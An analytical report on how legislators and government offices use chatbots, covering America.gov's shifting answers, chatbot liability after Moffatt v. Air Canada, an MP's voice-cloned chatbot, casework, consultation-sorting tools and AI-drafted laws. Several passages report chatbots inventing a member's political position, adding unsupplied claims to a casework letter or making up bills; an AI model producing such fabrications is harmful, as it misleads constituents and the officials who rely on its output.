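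Limits can also protect a chatbot's owner from embarrassment. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot built with Google that draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It answers questions about benefits and eligibility but can't yet file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Asked about the 2020 presidential election on the first day, it answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result, contradicting President Trump. A day later it replied to the same question, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", as The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports.

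Nobody outside the government knows for certain why the answer changed. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* treats the change as deliberate, and the similar wording of the refusals makes a new instruction likely. But the change was uneven. On 30 September the chatbot refused to answer a CNN reporter's question about whether Trump had inherited record inflation, but it still gave a direct answer to a similar question from AFP, the news agency behind the Straits Times report.

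The new refusals also covered questions that people might need answered. On the first day, a user asked how many people would lose Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because of Trump's budget law, and the chatbot gave the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance. The next day it refused to estimate how legislation would change Medicaid. For people who depend on Medicaid, that question is as much about a public service as about politics.

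A legislator's office would face the same temptation. If a member had voted for an unpopular benefit cut and the chatbot kept explaining the vote accurately, staff could add "benefits legislation" to the list of topics it declines. Constituents would then see only a polite refusal, which is the deflection Jackson fears. Publishing the list would make this harder to hide.

### Who answers for a wrong reply?

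Jackson cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a warning to Sewards. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the airline's website ruled this out, and Air Canada refused to pay. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to compensate him.

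Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The award was small, about 650 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to other businesses that let a chatbot deal with customers.

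People who rely on a public body are in a weaker position, because an official's mistake doesn't normally change what the law requires. If someone acts on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat, they still owe the tax and may face a penalty. Which? says that HMRC, the British tax authority, may be bound by its own incorrect advice only if it was reasonable for the taxpayer to rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. HMRC looks at whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off.

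The person who gave a house to a sister got a clear answer, which may well have influenced the gift, and the tax bill could be large. But the app repeatedly urges users to check the official guidance, so HMRC could reply that it wasn't reasonable to rely on the chatbot alone. Which? thinks a taxpayer is unlikely to escape a penalty by blaming the AI. Moffatt won partly because he had no reason to double-check. The warnings in the government's app are honest, but they move the risk to users by giving them a reason to check.

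A member's office neither sells the service nor decides the claim. If AI Mark had given a constituent the wrong deadline for a benefit appeal, the tribunal wouldn't have been bound by it. The MP could apologise and write in support of a late appeal, but couldn't make the tribunal accept it. A claim for compensation against the office would be uncertain to succeed. The office would mostly be accountable politically, which wouldn't replace a year's lost benefit.

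To challenge a wrong answer, constituents need proof of what the chatbot told them. LITRG advises people to take screenshots. GOV.UK Chat saves a user's conversations for 90 days and keeps logs for 12 months. An office could also email each person a copy of the exchange, with the name of someone to contact if the answer turns out to be wrong.

### An information service or an imitation?

Smith defends imitation by arguing that most people don't know their MP's name, voice or views, and that an MP has limited time to meet them. A familiar voice might draw in people who would never search a parliamentary website. Many constituents also write to ask for their MP's opinion, which a plain guide to council services can't give.

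But when a chatbot imitates a politician, constituents may have no way to check its answers. Anyone could look up the rule on tips that MyCity misstated, but Sewards had no public view on Iraq to compare with what AI Mark said in his voice. The model had produced a likely opinion for a Labour MP with his record, and a listener would have taken it for his, so the office had in effect delegated the choice of a position to the chatbot.

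A chatbot can commit the member politically, just as a letter from a junior staffer can, though it can't cast a vote and its promises wouldn't legally oblige the member to vote in a particular way. Suppose a chatbot tells a campaign group, in the member's own voice, that the member will oppose a new bypass, and someone records it. The member must then either oppose the bypass or explain that their official chatbot made up a pledge, and opponents will play the recording in either case.

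Giving a chatbot a copy of an MP's voice causes problems even when its answers are right. Jackson points out that public access to a programmable copy gives mischief-makers an opportunity. A text service avoids that risk and makes it easier to show links and dates. Some people find speech easier than typing, but an ordinary synthetic voice would serve them just as well.

An office can still tell people what its member thinks without imitating the member. The chatbot can answer in the third person from the public record, giving the date and a link, as in this invented example: "Ms Khan voted for the bill on 3 March and explained why in this speech." If there is no record, it can say that the member hasn't stated a position and offer to pass the question on. The Italian Chamber's DepuChat takes much the same approach. This format would have prevented the answer about Iraq, and it would have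 made the one about Universal Credit easier to catch, because the chatbot would have had to link to a vote that showed the opposite. It would probably also attract fewer unrelated requests than AI Mark, because it's less entertaining.

### Which questions need a person?

A chatbot's direct answers work best when the information is the same for everyone, the office or an agency has published it, and a mistake is easy to fix. Good examples include opening hours, surgery dates, how to report a pothole and how the member voted last week. Another is how to renew a lost provisional driving licence, which Cummings (2026) lists in *GOV.UK app* among the questions from GOV.UK Chat's users. The chatbot can also explain what documents to bring to a meeting with a caseworker, which saves the caseworker a phone call.

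Questions about deadlines and eligibility are harder to answer because the rules are public but their effect depends on the person's circumstances. The question about the heating payment is typical. For such questions, the chatbot should quote the rule with its conditions, avoid opening with yes or no, and offer to pass the case on.

A disputed entitlement should go to a caseworker from the start. Someone refused a disability benefit has usually heard the rule already from the agency. Their complaint is that the agency got the facts wrong or ignored a doctor's letter. A chatbot doesn't address that complaint by restating the rule, but a caseworker can read the file, ask for the missing evidence and write to the agency. Some people in the GOV.UK pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, but the service couldn't yet transfer them to one.

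Immigration questions that sound general can still depend on a particular visa, a date of entry or a past refusal. A wrong answer can lead to someone losing the right to stay in the country. People may also be afraid to disclose these facts, so the chatbot shouldn't ask for them. It can explain how to reach the caseworker privately and leave the rest to them.

When a user told AI Mark that a landlord was evicting them, it expressed sympathy and replied that "it's important to seek legal advice and support", according to Newsflare. Nothing in that reply is wrong, but a caseworker would ask for the date on the eviction notice to find out how soon the family needs help.

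An office can't leave messages about distress or threats until somebody reads the transcripts. If a constituent mentions suicide, or writes that a violent partner is on the way home, the chatbot should stop trying to solve the problem and show emergency and crisis numbers that staff have checked. It should also alert a person at once, and it shouldn't suggest that help is on the way unless it is. A threat against the member or the staff also needs an immediate alert, so that someone can quickly decide whether to call the police. An office that closes at six must either arrange for someone to receive these alerts at night or say clearly on the first screen that nobody will see a message until morning.

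## Can it help staff with casework and letters?

A caseworker should handle a disputed benefit, but much of the work is paperwork, which a chatbot can speed up. The following case shows where a chatbot does and doesn't help. The people, the benefit and its rules are invented.

### A stopped disability benefit

On 26 June an MP's office gets an email from Janet Pryce: "My brother Colin's disability money has stopped and nobody will tell us why. He had a stroke two years ago. Sorry to bother you, I know you're busy."

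At intake, a chatbot can summarise the case from this email alone and list what is missing, such as the name of the benefit and the date of the last payment. The caseworker phones Colin and learns that he has £40 left, his rent is due on Friday, and he moved house in March, none of which Janet thought to write down. The caseworker also notices that he struggles to find words, so he probably wouldn't fill in a form with twelve questions.

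The department won't discuss Colin's claim until he consents. Given his name and address, a chatbot can complete the consent form and explain it in plain English. The caseworker has to find out from Colin himself whether he understands it and whether he wants his sister to see his medical details. His consent lets the office contact the department, but it may not let staff paste his medical history into a commercial chatbot. US House rules forbid staff to give a chatbot constituents' information. Staff can avoid much of the problem by writing "the claimant" instead of his name and leaving out anything the task doesn't require.

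The office now has to find the right agency. The department pays the benefit, a private company assesses claimants for it, and the council helps Colin with his rent. A chatbot can list all three with their phone numbers if it knows the benefit and the postcode. The caseworker knows that the company can confirm a missed appointment but can't restart a payment, and she knows who in the department can. That contact tells her the department ended the award on 3 June because Colin had missed an assessment. The department had sent notice of both the appointment and the decision to his old address.

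A search of the office's documents finds the rule: "If a claimant misses an assessment without good reason, the department may end the award. The claimant has one month from the date of the decision to request a reconsideration." Given the date of the decision and the reason for it, the chatbot can work out that Colin has until 3 July, without needing his name or diagnosis. The caseworker sees that the case depends on "good reason" and asks Colin for proof that he reported his move, and he finds a text message from the department confirming it. She also knows from experience that a letter from an MP doesn't count as a request for reconsideration, so Colin has to make one himself. If nobody had written that down in the office's files, a chatbot could have drafted an excellent letter from the MP and Colin would still have missed his deadline.

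To draft the enquiry, the chatbot needs the dates, the reason and what the office is asking for. Staff can add the name and reference number afterwards. The draft may include a plausible detail that nobody supplied, such as a claim that Colin "has contacted the department repeatedly". If the department has no record of any calls, that claim will weaken a strong case. The caseworker deletes it, attaches the text message and asks the department to resume payments while it reconsiders. She also phones the council about the rent, which Janet's email didn't mention.

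Ordinary case software can already remind staff to chase a late reply. A chatbot can also compare the reply with the enquiry, even with the names removed, and point out, for example, that the department ignored a request for interim payments. The caseworker decides when to phone her contact again and when to ask the MP to write to a minister. Waiting for the department can be the longest stage of a case, since Britain's benefits department answers most letters from MPs late.

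Colin may phone for news in the meantime and get an intern. At the December 2025 hearing of the Committee on House Administration, Torres said she wants anyone who answers her office's phones to be able to tell callers where their case stands, without seeing their Social Security number. Ward, of the House Digital Service, answered that his team's proposed data store could have different access settings for different parts of a record. Constituents could also log in to check progress themselves. Torres said that nearly one in three working Americans have very few digital skills, and that new systems mustn't shut them out.

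In August the department restores Colin's benefit but refuses to pay for three of the weeks he missed. A chatbot can reduce the four-page decision to half a page of plain English. The decision may describe his health in detail, so the office should use only a system it has approved for such records. Because reading tires Colin, the caseworker phones him and explains what he could gain by challenging the refusal and how long it might take. He would need a person to talk to even more if the department had refused to restore the benefit at all.

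New Jersey uses chatbots in roughly this way. Noveck told the hearing that people still answer the state's phones, using a chatbot to look things up, and that the time it takes to answer a call has fallen from 40 minutes to three. The state modernised its call centres with several new practices, so the drop isn't all due to the chatbot. Many of the calls are also probably simpler than Colin's.

Finished cases can also reveal wider problems. If nine other constituents lost benefits after the department wrote to their old addresses, the MP can raise the fault with the minister as well as settle the ten cases. Ward said the House is testing a tool called Case Compass that combines and analyses casework to help members spot such patterns.

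### Who gets help first?

Before the caseworker could do any of this, somebody had to open Janet's email. Suppose the office gets 30 new cases a week and can start work on 25. A program marks ten of the new cases as urgent, and staff take those first. That leaves time to start 15 others each week, but 20 arrive, so the queue grows by five a week. After ten weeks it holds 50 cases, and a new case at the back waits more than three weeks. If the program had put Colin's case at the back, nobody would have read about him until two weeks after his deadline. He would have lost his best chance of getting the money back, even though the program hadn't refused him anything.

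Janet's email is easy to misjudge because it is short and apologetic and mentions no deadline. Someone else may have written "URGENT" above a complaint about a parking fine. A model that judges urgency from the text is likely to favour people who know what to write. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, warned in written testimony to the December hearing that badly designed systems could distort representation by "privileging the loudest or most automated voices". He was writing about opinions, but the same could happen with requests for help.

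Staff can be unfair as well. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes how researchers looked for discrimination by emailing legislators under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names and comparing the response rates. An office can test its sorting program in the same way, and more easily than it can test its staff, by entering one case under several names and in several writing styles.

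It would be safer still to ask everyone the same few questions, such as whether they face a deadline or could lose their home, and to let the program move cases up the queue but never down. A caseworker should also glance at every new case on the day it arrives. At 20 seconds each, 30 cases a week would take ten minutes.

### Letters on policy

Letters on policy usually contain less private information than casework, but a mistake in the reply can misrepresent the member's views. Suppose an MP gets 400 emails about a proposed ban on parking on pavements, and 340 of them use a campaign's standard text. A program can group those quickly. It should also pick out anything a sender has added, because one of the 340 may end with a line about the sender's brother, whose benefit has been stopped.

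The program then searches for the MP's stated position. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Stephanie Bice, asked how a chatbot could give answers suited to each office when she and Torres might disagree about farming. Noveck replied that her students and the POPVOX Foundation had built and tested a chatbot for one member, loaded with that member's position statements and draft bills. She recommends starting with tools for staff and restricting the tools' answers to such documents. If the MP has never taken a position on pavement parking, the draft should leave the position blank so that the MP has to choose one.

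Once the MP has a position, the chatbot can draft a standard reply to the campaign and adapt it for the other 60 people. One may be a wheelchair user who can't get past parked cars, and another may be a carer with nowhere else to park her van. Staff check the MP's position, the facts and any promises in each letter before sending it. The standard reply deserves the longest check because a mistake in it would reach 340 people.

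Mike Reader, the Labour MP for Northampton South, defends drafting with AI in PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP* (2025). A passenger behind him on a train had photographed his screen while he was using ChatGPT to refine a reply to a constituent, and sent the pictures to national newspapers. Reader gets more than 500 emails a week. He employs caseworkers for complex cases and policy mail, and helps when they have too much email. He has given the tool his policies, priorities and red lines. His office uses a closed system that feeds no data back into the model, and he says a person always checks, edits and personalises the reply. These are sensible precautions, though a closed system doesn't prevent people nearby from seeing the screen.

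Jermy, the MP who would rather hire specialist caseworkers than use AI, argues in The House that families of children with special educational needs usually come to their MP as a last resort. He writes that they need compassion and someone who treats them as the expert on their own child. He says the number of staff MPs employ rose by 78% between 1999 and 2021, but that the work has grown much faster.

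Reader also leaves complex cases to people, so the two MPs disagree less than their headlines suggest. Colin's case supports Jermy, since it was the caseworker who knew that an MP's letter wouldn't protect the deadline. It also gives Reader an argument, because the caseworker would have more time for phone calls if she spent less time drafting. Jermy's plan would cost more public money than a drafting tool, though he doesn't say how much.

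### How people judge the replies

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, and several colleagues tested such drafts with GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), they asked 120 people to act as legislators' staff. Each answered three emails on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. Forty wrote unaided, 40 could request suggested sentences, and 40 could request a complete draft.

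Complete drafts cut the average time for all three emails from 16.4 minutes to 8.5. Suggested sentences hardly helped, at 15.8 minutes, probably because people spent time choosing between them. Complete drafts saved about 2.6 minutes an email, which would be about 22 hours a week on Reader's 500 emails. A real office would save less, because it answers campaign mail in bulk and has to check the facts and the member's position, which the participants didn't have to do.

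The participants changed little of the model's text, which made up about three quarters of the final replies. They accepted the draft unedited in 31 of 120 cases and discarded it in only two. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may partly explain why they edited so little, though they also had little reason to care about imaginary constituents. One participant complained that most of the suggested sentences began with "I agree!", which in a real letter would commit the member to the constituent's view.

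Fu and colleagues then showed replies to 1,000 other people, who rated how far they agreed that each was "helpful and reasonable". The replies included unedited GPT-3 drafts and generic replies that legislators had sent to real enquiries. Half the readers saw a label on the replies written by or with AI. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Without a label | With a label |
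|---|---|---|
| Generic auto-reply | 0.24 | No AI used |
| Written by a person unaided | 0.57 | No AI used |
| Complete AI draft that a person could edit | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AI draft sent without human editing | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Even the labelled automatic replies did about as well as the human ones, and far better than the generic ones. The label's effect on the edited drafts could be due to chance. Its effect on the automatic replies is unclear because the paper's p-value of 0.07 doesn't match its test statistic of 2.67. That statistic implies a p-value of about 0.008, which would make chance an unlikely explanation.

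These ratings measure how well a reply reads. The people who wrote unaided were paid volunteers who lacked the knowledge an office has. The readers could not check whether a reply was true or matched any member's views, so a fluent letter with the wrong deadline could have scored well.

Kreps and Maurice Jakesch ran a closely related experiment on trust, which The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes. Each participant read four replies and rated whether the legislator could be trusted. Three of the replies involved AI: one that a person wrote with AI support, one that AI generated under strong human oversight, and one that AI generated alone. The fourth was either an ordinary human reply or a generic one. Only some participants knew which replies involved AI. Generic replies earned little trust, and the AI replies earned more, particularly those with human involvement. This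 experiment shares two authors and much of its design with the one by Fu and colleagues, and may share its data, so it is weak independent confirmation.

In a second experiment, Kreps and Jakesch compared relevant, responsive AI replies with irrelevant ones. Fu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that poor output, such as repetitive text, may damage constituents' trust. The GovLab, whose students were building a chatbot for a member of Congress, concludes that generative AI increases trust. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a good AI reply earns more trust than a form letter. Kreps and Jakesch warn against overstating their results.

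Models have improved greatly since then and many more people have used one, which might make AI replies more acceptable. But later research on disclosure is less encouraging. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies from several fields and finds that telling people about AI use often lowers their trust. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure consistently reduced trust in the person or organisation that had used AI, though less among people who viewed AI favourably. Another study in the review found that readers trusted text with an AI label as much as text without one, but thought its writer less qualified and less hard-working. Constituents might likewise think less of an MP who used AI, even if they thought the letter itself was good.

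In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 70.8% of respondents said they trusted language models at least somewhat for information about public services. They trusted the models more than newspapers, television or social media, but less than experts or an online search. But asking a chatbot about public services is different from getting its reply in an MP's name. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people surveyed in Britain and Japan are open to MPs using AI as a tool but strongly oppose handing decisions to it.

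Americans seem wary of chatbots in this role. In autumn 2025 Neblo's team surveyed 1,001 adults, and only 21% thought a chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way to engage. Neblo told the hearing that 80% found chatbots unacceptable "for matters of substance". That figure isn't in his written testimony, and it may count everyone who didn't call a chatbot effective, including people with no opinion.

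None of these newer findings comes from showing people a letter that a current model wrote for their own representative. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how AI-written messages affect political attitudes and behaviour, which should help fill the gap. Until there is better evidence, an office has good reason to disclose its use of AI, even if this reduces trust somewhat. The users in Fu's experiment were keen to have complete drafts for their own email but less comfortable with their legislators using them. People who feel that way would probably rather hear about it from their MP than from someone else.

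### When constituents use chatbots too

In 2020 Kreps and Douglas Kriner, also of Cornell, tested whether legislators would answer mail that a machine had written. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health care and education. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators.

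Legislators answered 17.3% of the letters written by people and 15.4% of those written by the machine, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The gap is small but, with so many emails, unlikely to be chance. In the researchers' own account, published by Brookings, response rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, the machine's letters got slightly more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, taxes and reproductive rights, their response rates were about four percentage points lower.

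Gothamist's headline is overstated, because an office with a policy of answering all local mail would reply to a letter even if it suspected a machine had written it. Some recipients did notice mistakes. One letter began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." A current model would rarely make that mistake, and it could easily add a street name and a local grievance to make the sender sound like a constituent.

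Letters influence what legislators work on. In The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, Kreps says many studies show this. Writing a letter used to take effort, so a hundred different letters about a hospital suggested that a hundred people cared about it. A language model makes this evidence easy to fake. When the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million comments. One student generated about seven million of them with a script. The fraud was easy to detect because only 6% of all the comments were unique, but a language model could have made every comment different.

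Ward told the December hearing that citizens and advocacy groups already use AI to reach and influence Congress. In *Arguing with the machine*, Kevin McCabe describes the effect from a legislator's perspective. A constituent with a cheap subscription can produce a polished 2,500-word rebuttal in 30 seconds, and a legislator who takes it seriously may spend hours checking its claims. He says legislators around the country report long exchanges in which each answer brings another essay in the same style. He will keep answering serious questions, including hostile ones, but refuses to treat machine-written manifestos as genuine engagement.

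McCabe is right about the imbalance in effort, but one of the signs he looks for is a style that doesn't match the writer's education or background. Relying on it could lead an office to ignore the people a chatbot helps most. If Janet had used one to write a formal letter about her brother Colin's stopped benefit, the problem would have been just as real. Detection software has a similar problem. Brookings reported in 2023 that it could reach nearly 90% accuracy. If 100 of an office's 1,000 letters were machine-written and the software classified 90% of each kind correctly, it would flag 90 machine-written letters and 90 human-written ones. Even a correct flag wouldn't show that the sender was insincere or lived elsewhere. It's more useful to check the sender's address and ask what they want the member to do.

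People may also write less if they think machines have drowned them out. The Conversation's *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy* describes a survey experiment on generative AI in political communication in which the treated group, compared with a control group, expected legislators to pay less attention to emails and thought emails less effective at changing policy. They still supported the use of AI. The same research suggests that AI tools don't by themselves bring in people who have historically had little chance to speak to politicians.

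Mail was a poor guide to public opinion even before chatbots. In Neblo's survey, 22% of Americans said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year, though he thinks the true figure is about one in seven because people overstate such contact. Graduates were more likely to get in touch. More than 40% of those who hadn't made contact believed that members didn't care about their concerns.

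An office that uses AI to count opinions in its inbox could make the count look more reliable than it is. Ward suggested that a member invited to support a bill might one day see data from constituents who favour or oppose it. If the data came from letters, a count of 600 in favour and 200 against could mean that one side had better software for writing them. Harris, an expert on congressional technology, and her co-author warn in a Brennan Center essay of an arms race between AI-written comments and AI-assisted processing. The race would waste resources if the comments neither represented the public nor contained anything new and reliable.

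Using AI to sort public input can be more useful when an office wants ideas than when it counts submissions as votes. Noveck told the hearing that Brazil's Senate received 69,000 public questions for 440 hearings in 2024, up from 46,000 for 546 hearings the year before. AI helps staff there remove duplicates and group similar questions. A good question is useful to a senator even if a chatbot helped write it. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation described a similar Brazilian system that groups detailed comments on bills and passes the results to policymakers.

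To find out what constituents in general think, an office has to approach people who don't write. Neblo invites a random sample of constituents to an online forum with their member. He wants AI to be a "subsidy for human attention, not a substitute", handling routine requests and counting opinions so that staff have time for such forums. He reports that 94% of participants called the forums very valuable for democracy and would attend another. But Neblo designs these forums himself, and people who accept an invitation may be easier to please than those who ignore it. Members and staff who took part also found the forums valuable, he says, but lack the time to hold them regularly. They could use some of the hours they save on drafting to hold more of them.

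## What help can it give with researching and drafting laws?

Members can learn from letters and forums what some people want, but writing a bill also requires facts, evidence from the people it would affect, exact wording and an explanation that other members can follow. Chatbots and related tools now help with all of this, but they save time only where checking the output takes less effort than doing the work by hand.

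### Background research

Members of Congress and their staff use chatbots for research and to prepare for hearings. While working on a housing bill that passed this year, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Senator Elizabeth Warren uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information. Staff on one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions.

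No one checks such answers unless the person asking chooses to. Staff told the Post that chatbots occasionally invent bills. An invented bill is easy to catch because anyone can look up its number, but it is much harder to notice that the chatbot left out a real bill or a good witness.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a nonpartisan part of the Library of Congress, writes reports and bill summaries for Congress. At a House hearing on 6 March 2026, the Acting Librarian of Congress asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform so that CRS could train models on confidential congressional data. He also said that CRS could not accept a single hallucination or bad citation, so the Library was moving "very cautiously". In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson replied for the POPVOX Foundation that no AI system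 can meet this standard today. She argued that the platform will go unused if the Library insists on it. CRS has been testing AI on bill summaries for years, and thousands of bills still lack summaries.

The Librarian has good reason to be strict, because both parties rely on CRS and one made-up citation would give members grounds to doubt its other reports. But he could apply his standard to what CRS publishes rather than to what the model produces, since an analyst can check a draft summary against the bill and correct it. If a summary takes two hours to write and half an hour to check, the same staff could produce four times as many, but the tool would save no time if checking also took two hours. Wilson's testimony gives neither figure, so it doesn't show that AI would clear the backlog.

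CRS could also publish summaries without checking them. Suppose it did so for 5,000 bills and 2% of the summaries were seriously wrong. Members would get 4,900 sound summaries and 100 misleading ones for bills that now have no summary. These would help a staffer decide which bills to read, but a member about to vote on one of the 100 bills with misleading summaries would be better off without one.

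Members are already using chatbots while the Library decides. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. He told the Post that you can't know whether its answers are completely right, "but they put you on the right path". If CRS moves slowly out of caution, members may rely on a less careful source, which supports Wilson's case.

Other parliaments use AI to make their records easier to search. *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (Araco, Battistoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in the Italian Senate that suggests subject labels for each article of a bill, choosing from a list of more than 3,000. Researchers trained it on 24,000 articles that Senate staff had labelled over 20 years. Officials approve the labels before the bill goes on the website.

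Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a program called Ulysses to analyse and classify legislative material. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that the Chamber is adding an internal chatbot, Ulysses Chat, and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. He says the Chamber promises strong security and transparency, but he gives no measure of how well the tools work.

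### Reading consultation responses

Governments often ask the public to comment before they legislate. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses.

Consult finds common themes in all the written answers to a question and condenses them into a short list. Officials can merge, split, rename or add themes. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and officials can correct these assignments. Consult then counts how often each theme came up.

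In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, who work for the team that built Consult, tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials reviewed every answer and left Consult's themes unchanged in 60% of cases. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool adds a wrong theme or misses a right one, was 0.76. For example, an answer scores 0.8 if Consult chooses themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C.

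People also disagree about themes. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time. Consult came close to that level, but the Scottish reviewers saw its choices before making their own, which probably made them agree with it more often.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes matters more to policymakers than the exact counts, and they found that Consult's order was nearly identical to the order after reviewers' corrections. But in the question they use as an illustration, the top theme changed. Consult put theme A first, with 318 mentions to 277 for theme B. After the corrections, B led by 329 to 250, so a minister who asked only for the public's main concern could have got the wrong answer. In two other questions, one theme moved five places.

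Consult was also poor at detecting when a theme was missing. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. But they later realised that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list and were lost when it was condensed. The officials who approve the short list therefore have a lot of influence over what ministers hear. They found this stage slow and mentally demanding.

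Counting responses by theme can hide the most useful one, even when the count is accurate. Suppose one nurse writes that the proposed rules would accidentally ban a treatment she uses on burn scars. A person reading her response would tell the drafters, but a chart of themes would count it as just one response.

The government's best-known use of Consult was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* (2025) claims that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240 (about half a penny a response), and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

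The experts probably checked only a sample of the 50,000 answers in those 22 hours. In Scotland, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per answer, and at that speed 22 hours is enough for about 3,400 answers, or less than 7% of the total. Checking a sample would fit the UK government's plan, announced in May 2025, to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although officials would always review the themes and the sorting. The water team also read stakeholders' responses in detail by hand, so a water company could expect a person to read its response, but a householder's response may have been sorted without anyone reading it.

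The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a single group. If matches were independent, a third group of people who agreed with each of the others 55% of the time would match at least one of them about 80% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. On that evidence, it sorted the water responses at least as consistently as people did.

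Consistent sorting doesn't make the responses representative. The Independent Water Commission added answers from campaign surveys to its main analysis where the surveys asked the same questions as it did, which greatly increased the number of responses to some questions, according to its *Interim summary of responses*. A theme can therefore rank high because a campaign was well organised. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that governments could prevent consultations from being flooded with responses by letting each citizen speak only once. That would require some proof of identity, which might put off people with good reason to stay anonymous.

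### Comparing amendments

Once a bill reaches parliament, members propose changes to it, sometimes in huge numbers. On 23 September 2015, the Italian Senate received 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform, all generated by an algorithm to delay the reform. Senate staff put them in order in three days with GEM, an in-house program that was still experimental. The Senate's president rejected nearly all of them because examining so many would have blocked the chamber's work indefinitely.

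GEM has been in regular use since 2016. It takes in the amendments that senators submit electronically and proposes an order for the votes. For each article, it puts amendments that would delete the whole article first, then those that would replace it, then those that would delete, replace or add parts. The order matters because if the Senate votes to delete an article, the other amendments have nothing left to change. Staff check the order before the list goes to print.

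Since 2021 a second program, Similis, has grouped amendments with similar wording. The Senate debates identical amendments together and votes on them once, so staff need to find them quickly. Similis groups even thousands of amendments in seconds on an ordinary computer. IPU's *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool* describes how staff can change the similarity setting and run it again if the groups look wrong. IPU's *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments* reports that staff then review, correct and approve the result.

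Similis compares words, so it works well on short amendments that share many of them. When Alessandro Sajeva and colleagues tested a language model as an alternative, they found that Similis does worse on longer amendments that make the same point in different words. It can also rate amendments as similar when their meanings differ. "Within 30 days" and "within 300 days" differ by one digit, but the second could make a business wait ten times as long for a permit. If staff wrongly treated the two as identical, a senator could lose a separate vote.

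The UK House of Commons uses a similar method on written questions, which MPs put to ministers. The rules restrict questions that a minister has already answered. A new AI feature takes each question and lists earlier ones that are at least 80% similar. In August 2026 the Conservative MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how accurate it was. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), gives the 80% threshold but no accuracy figure. The threshold measures how alike two texts are, not how many duplicates the tool misses or how many of its matches are wrong. The office that handles questions finds the tool helpful for identical or nearly identical texts. Its staff also use older search tools, and they, rather than the AI, decide whether the rules prevent an MP from asking a question.

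### Drafting the text

A drafter can give a chatbot an aim, and perhaps the existing law, and have it draft clauses. A Republican aide told the Post that he uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI to write legislation and for research and speeches. House guidance allows a chatbot to help write a bill but not to finalise it.

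The best-known example comes from Porto Alegre in southern Brazil. In 2023 a city councillor, Ramiro Rosário, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. According to an Associated Press report that November, he used a 49-word prompt and submitted the result without telling his colleagues where it came from. All 36 councillors approved it. Rosário waited until the ordinance took effect to reveal that he had used ChatGPT, and said the council would never have voted on it if he had told them earlier.

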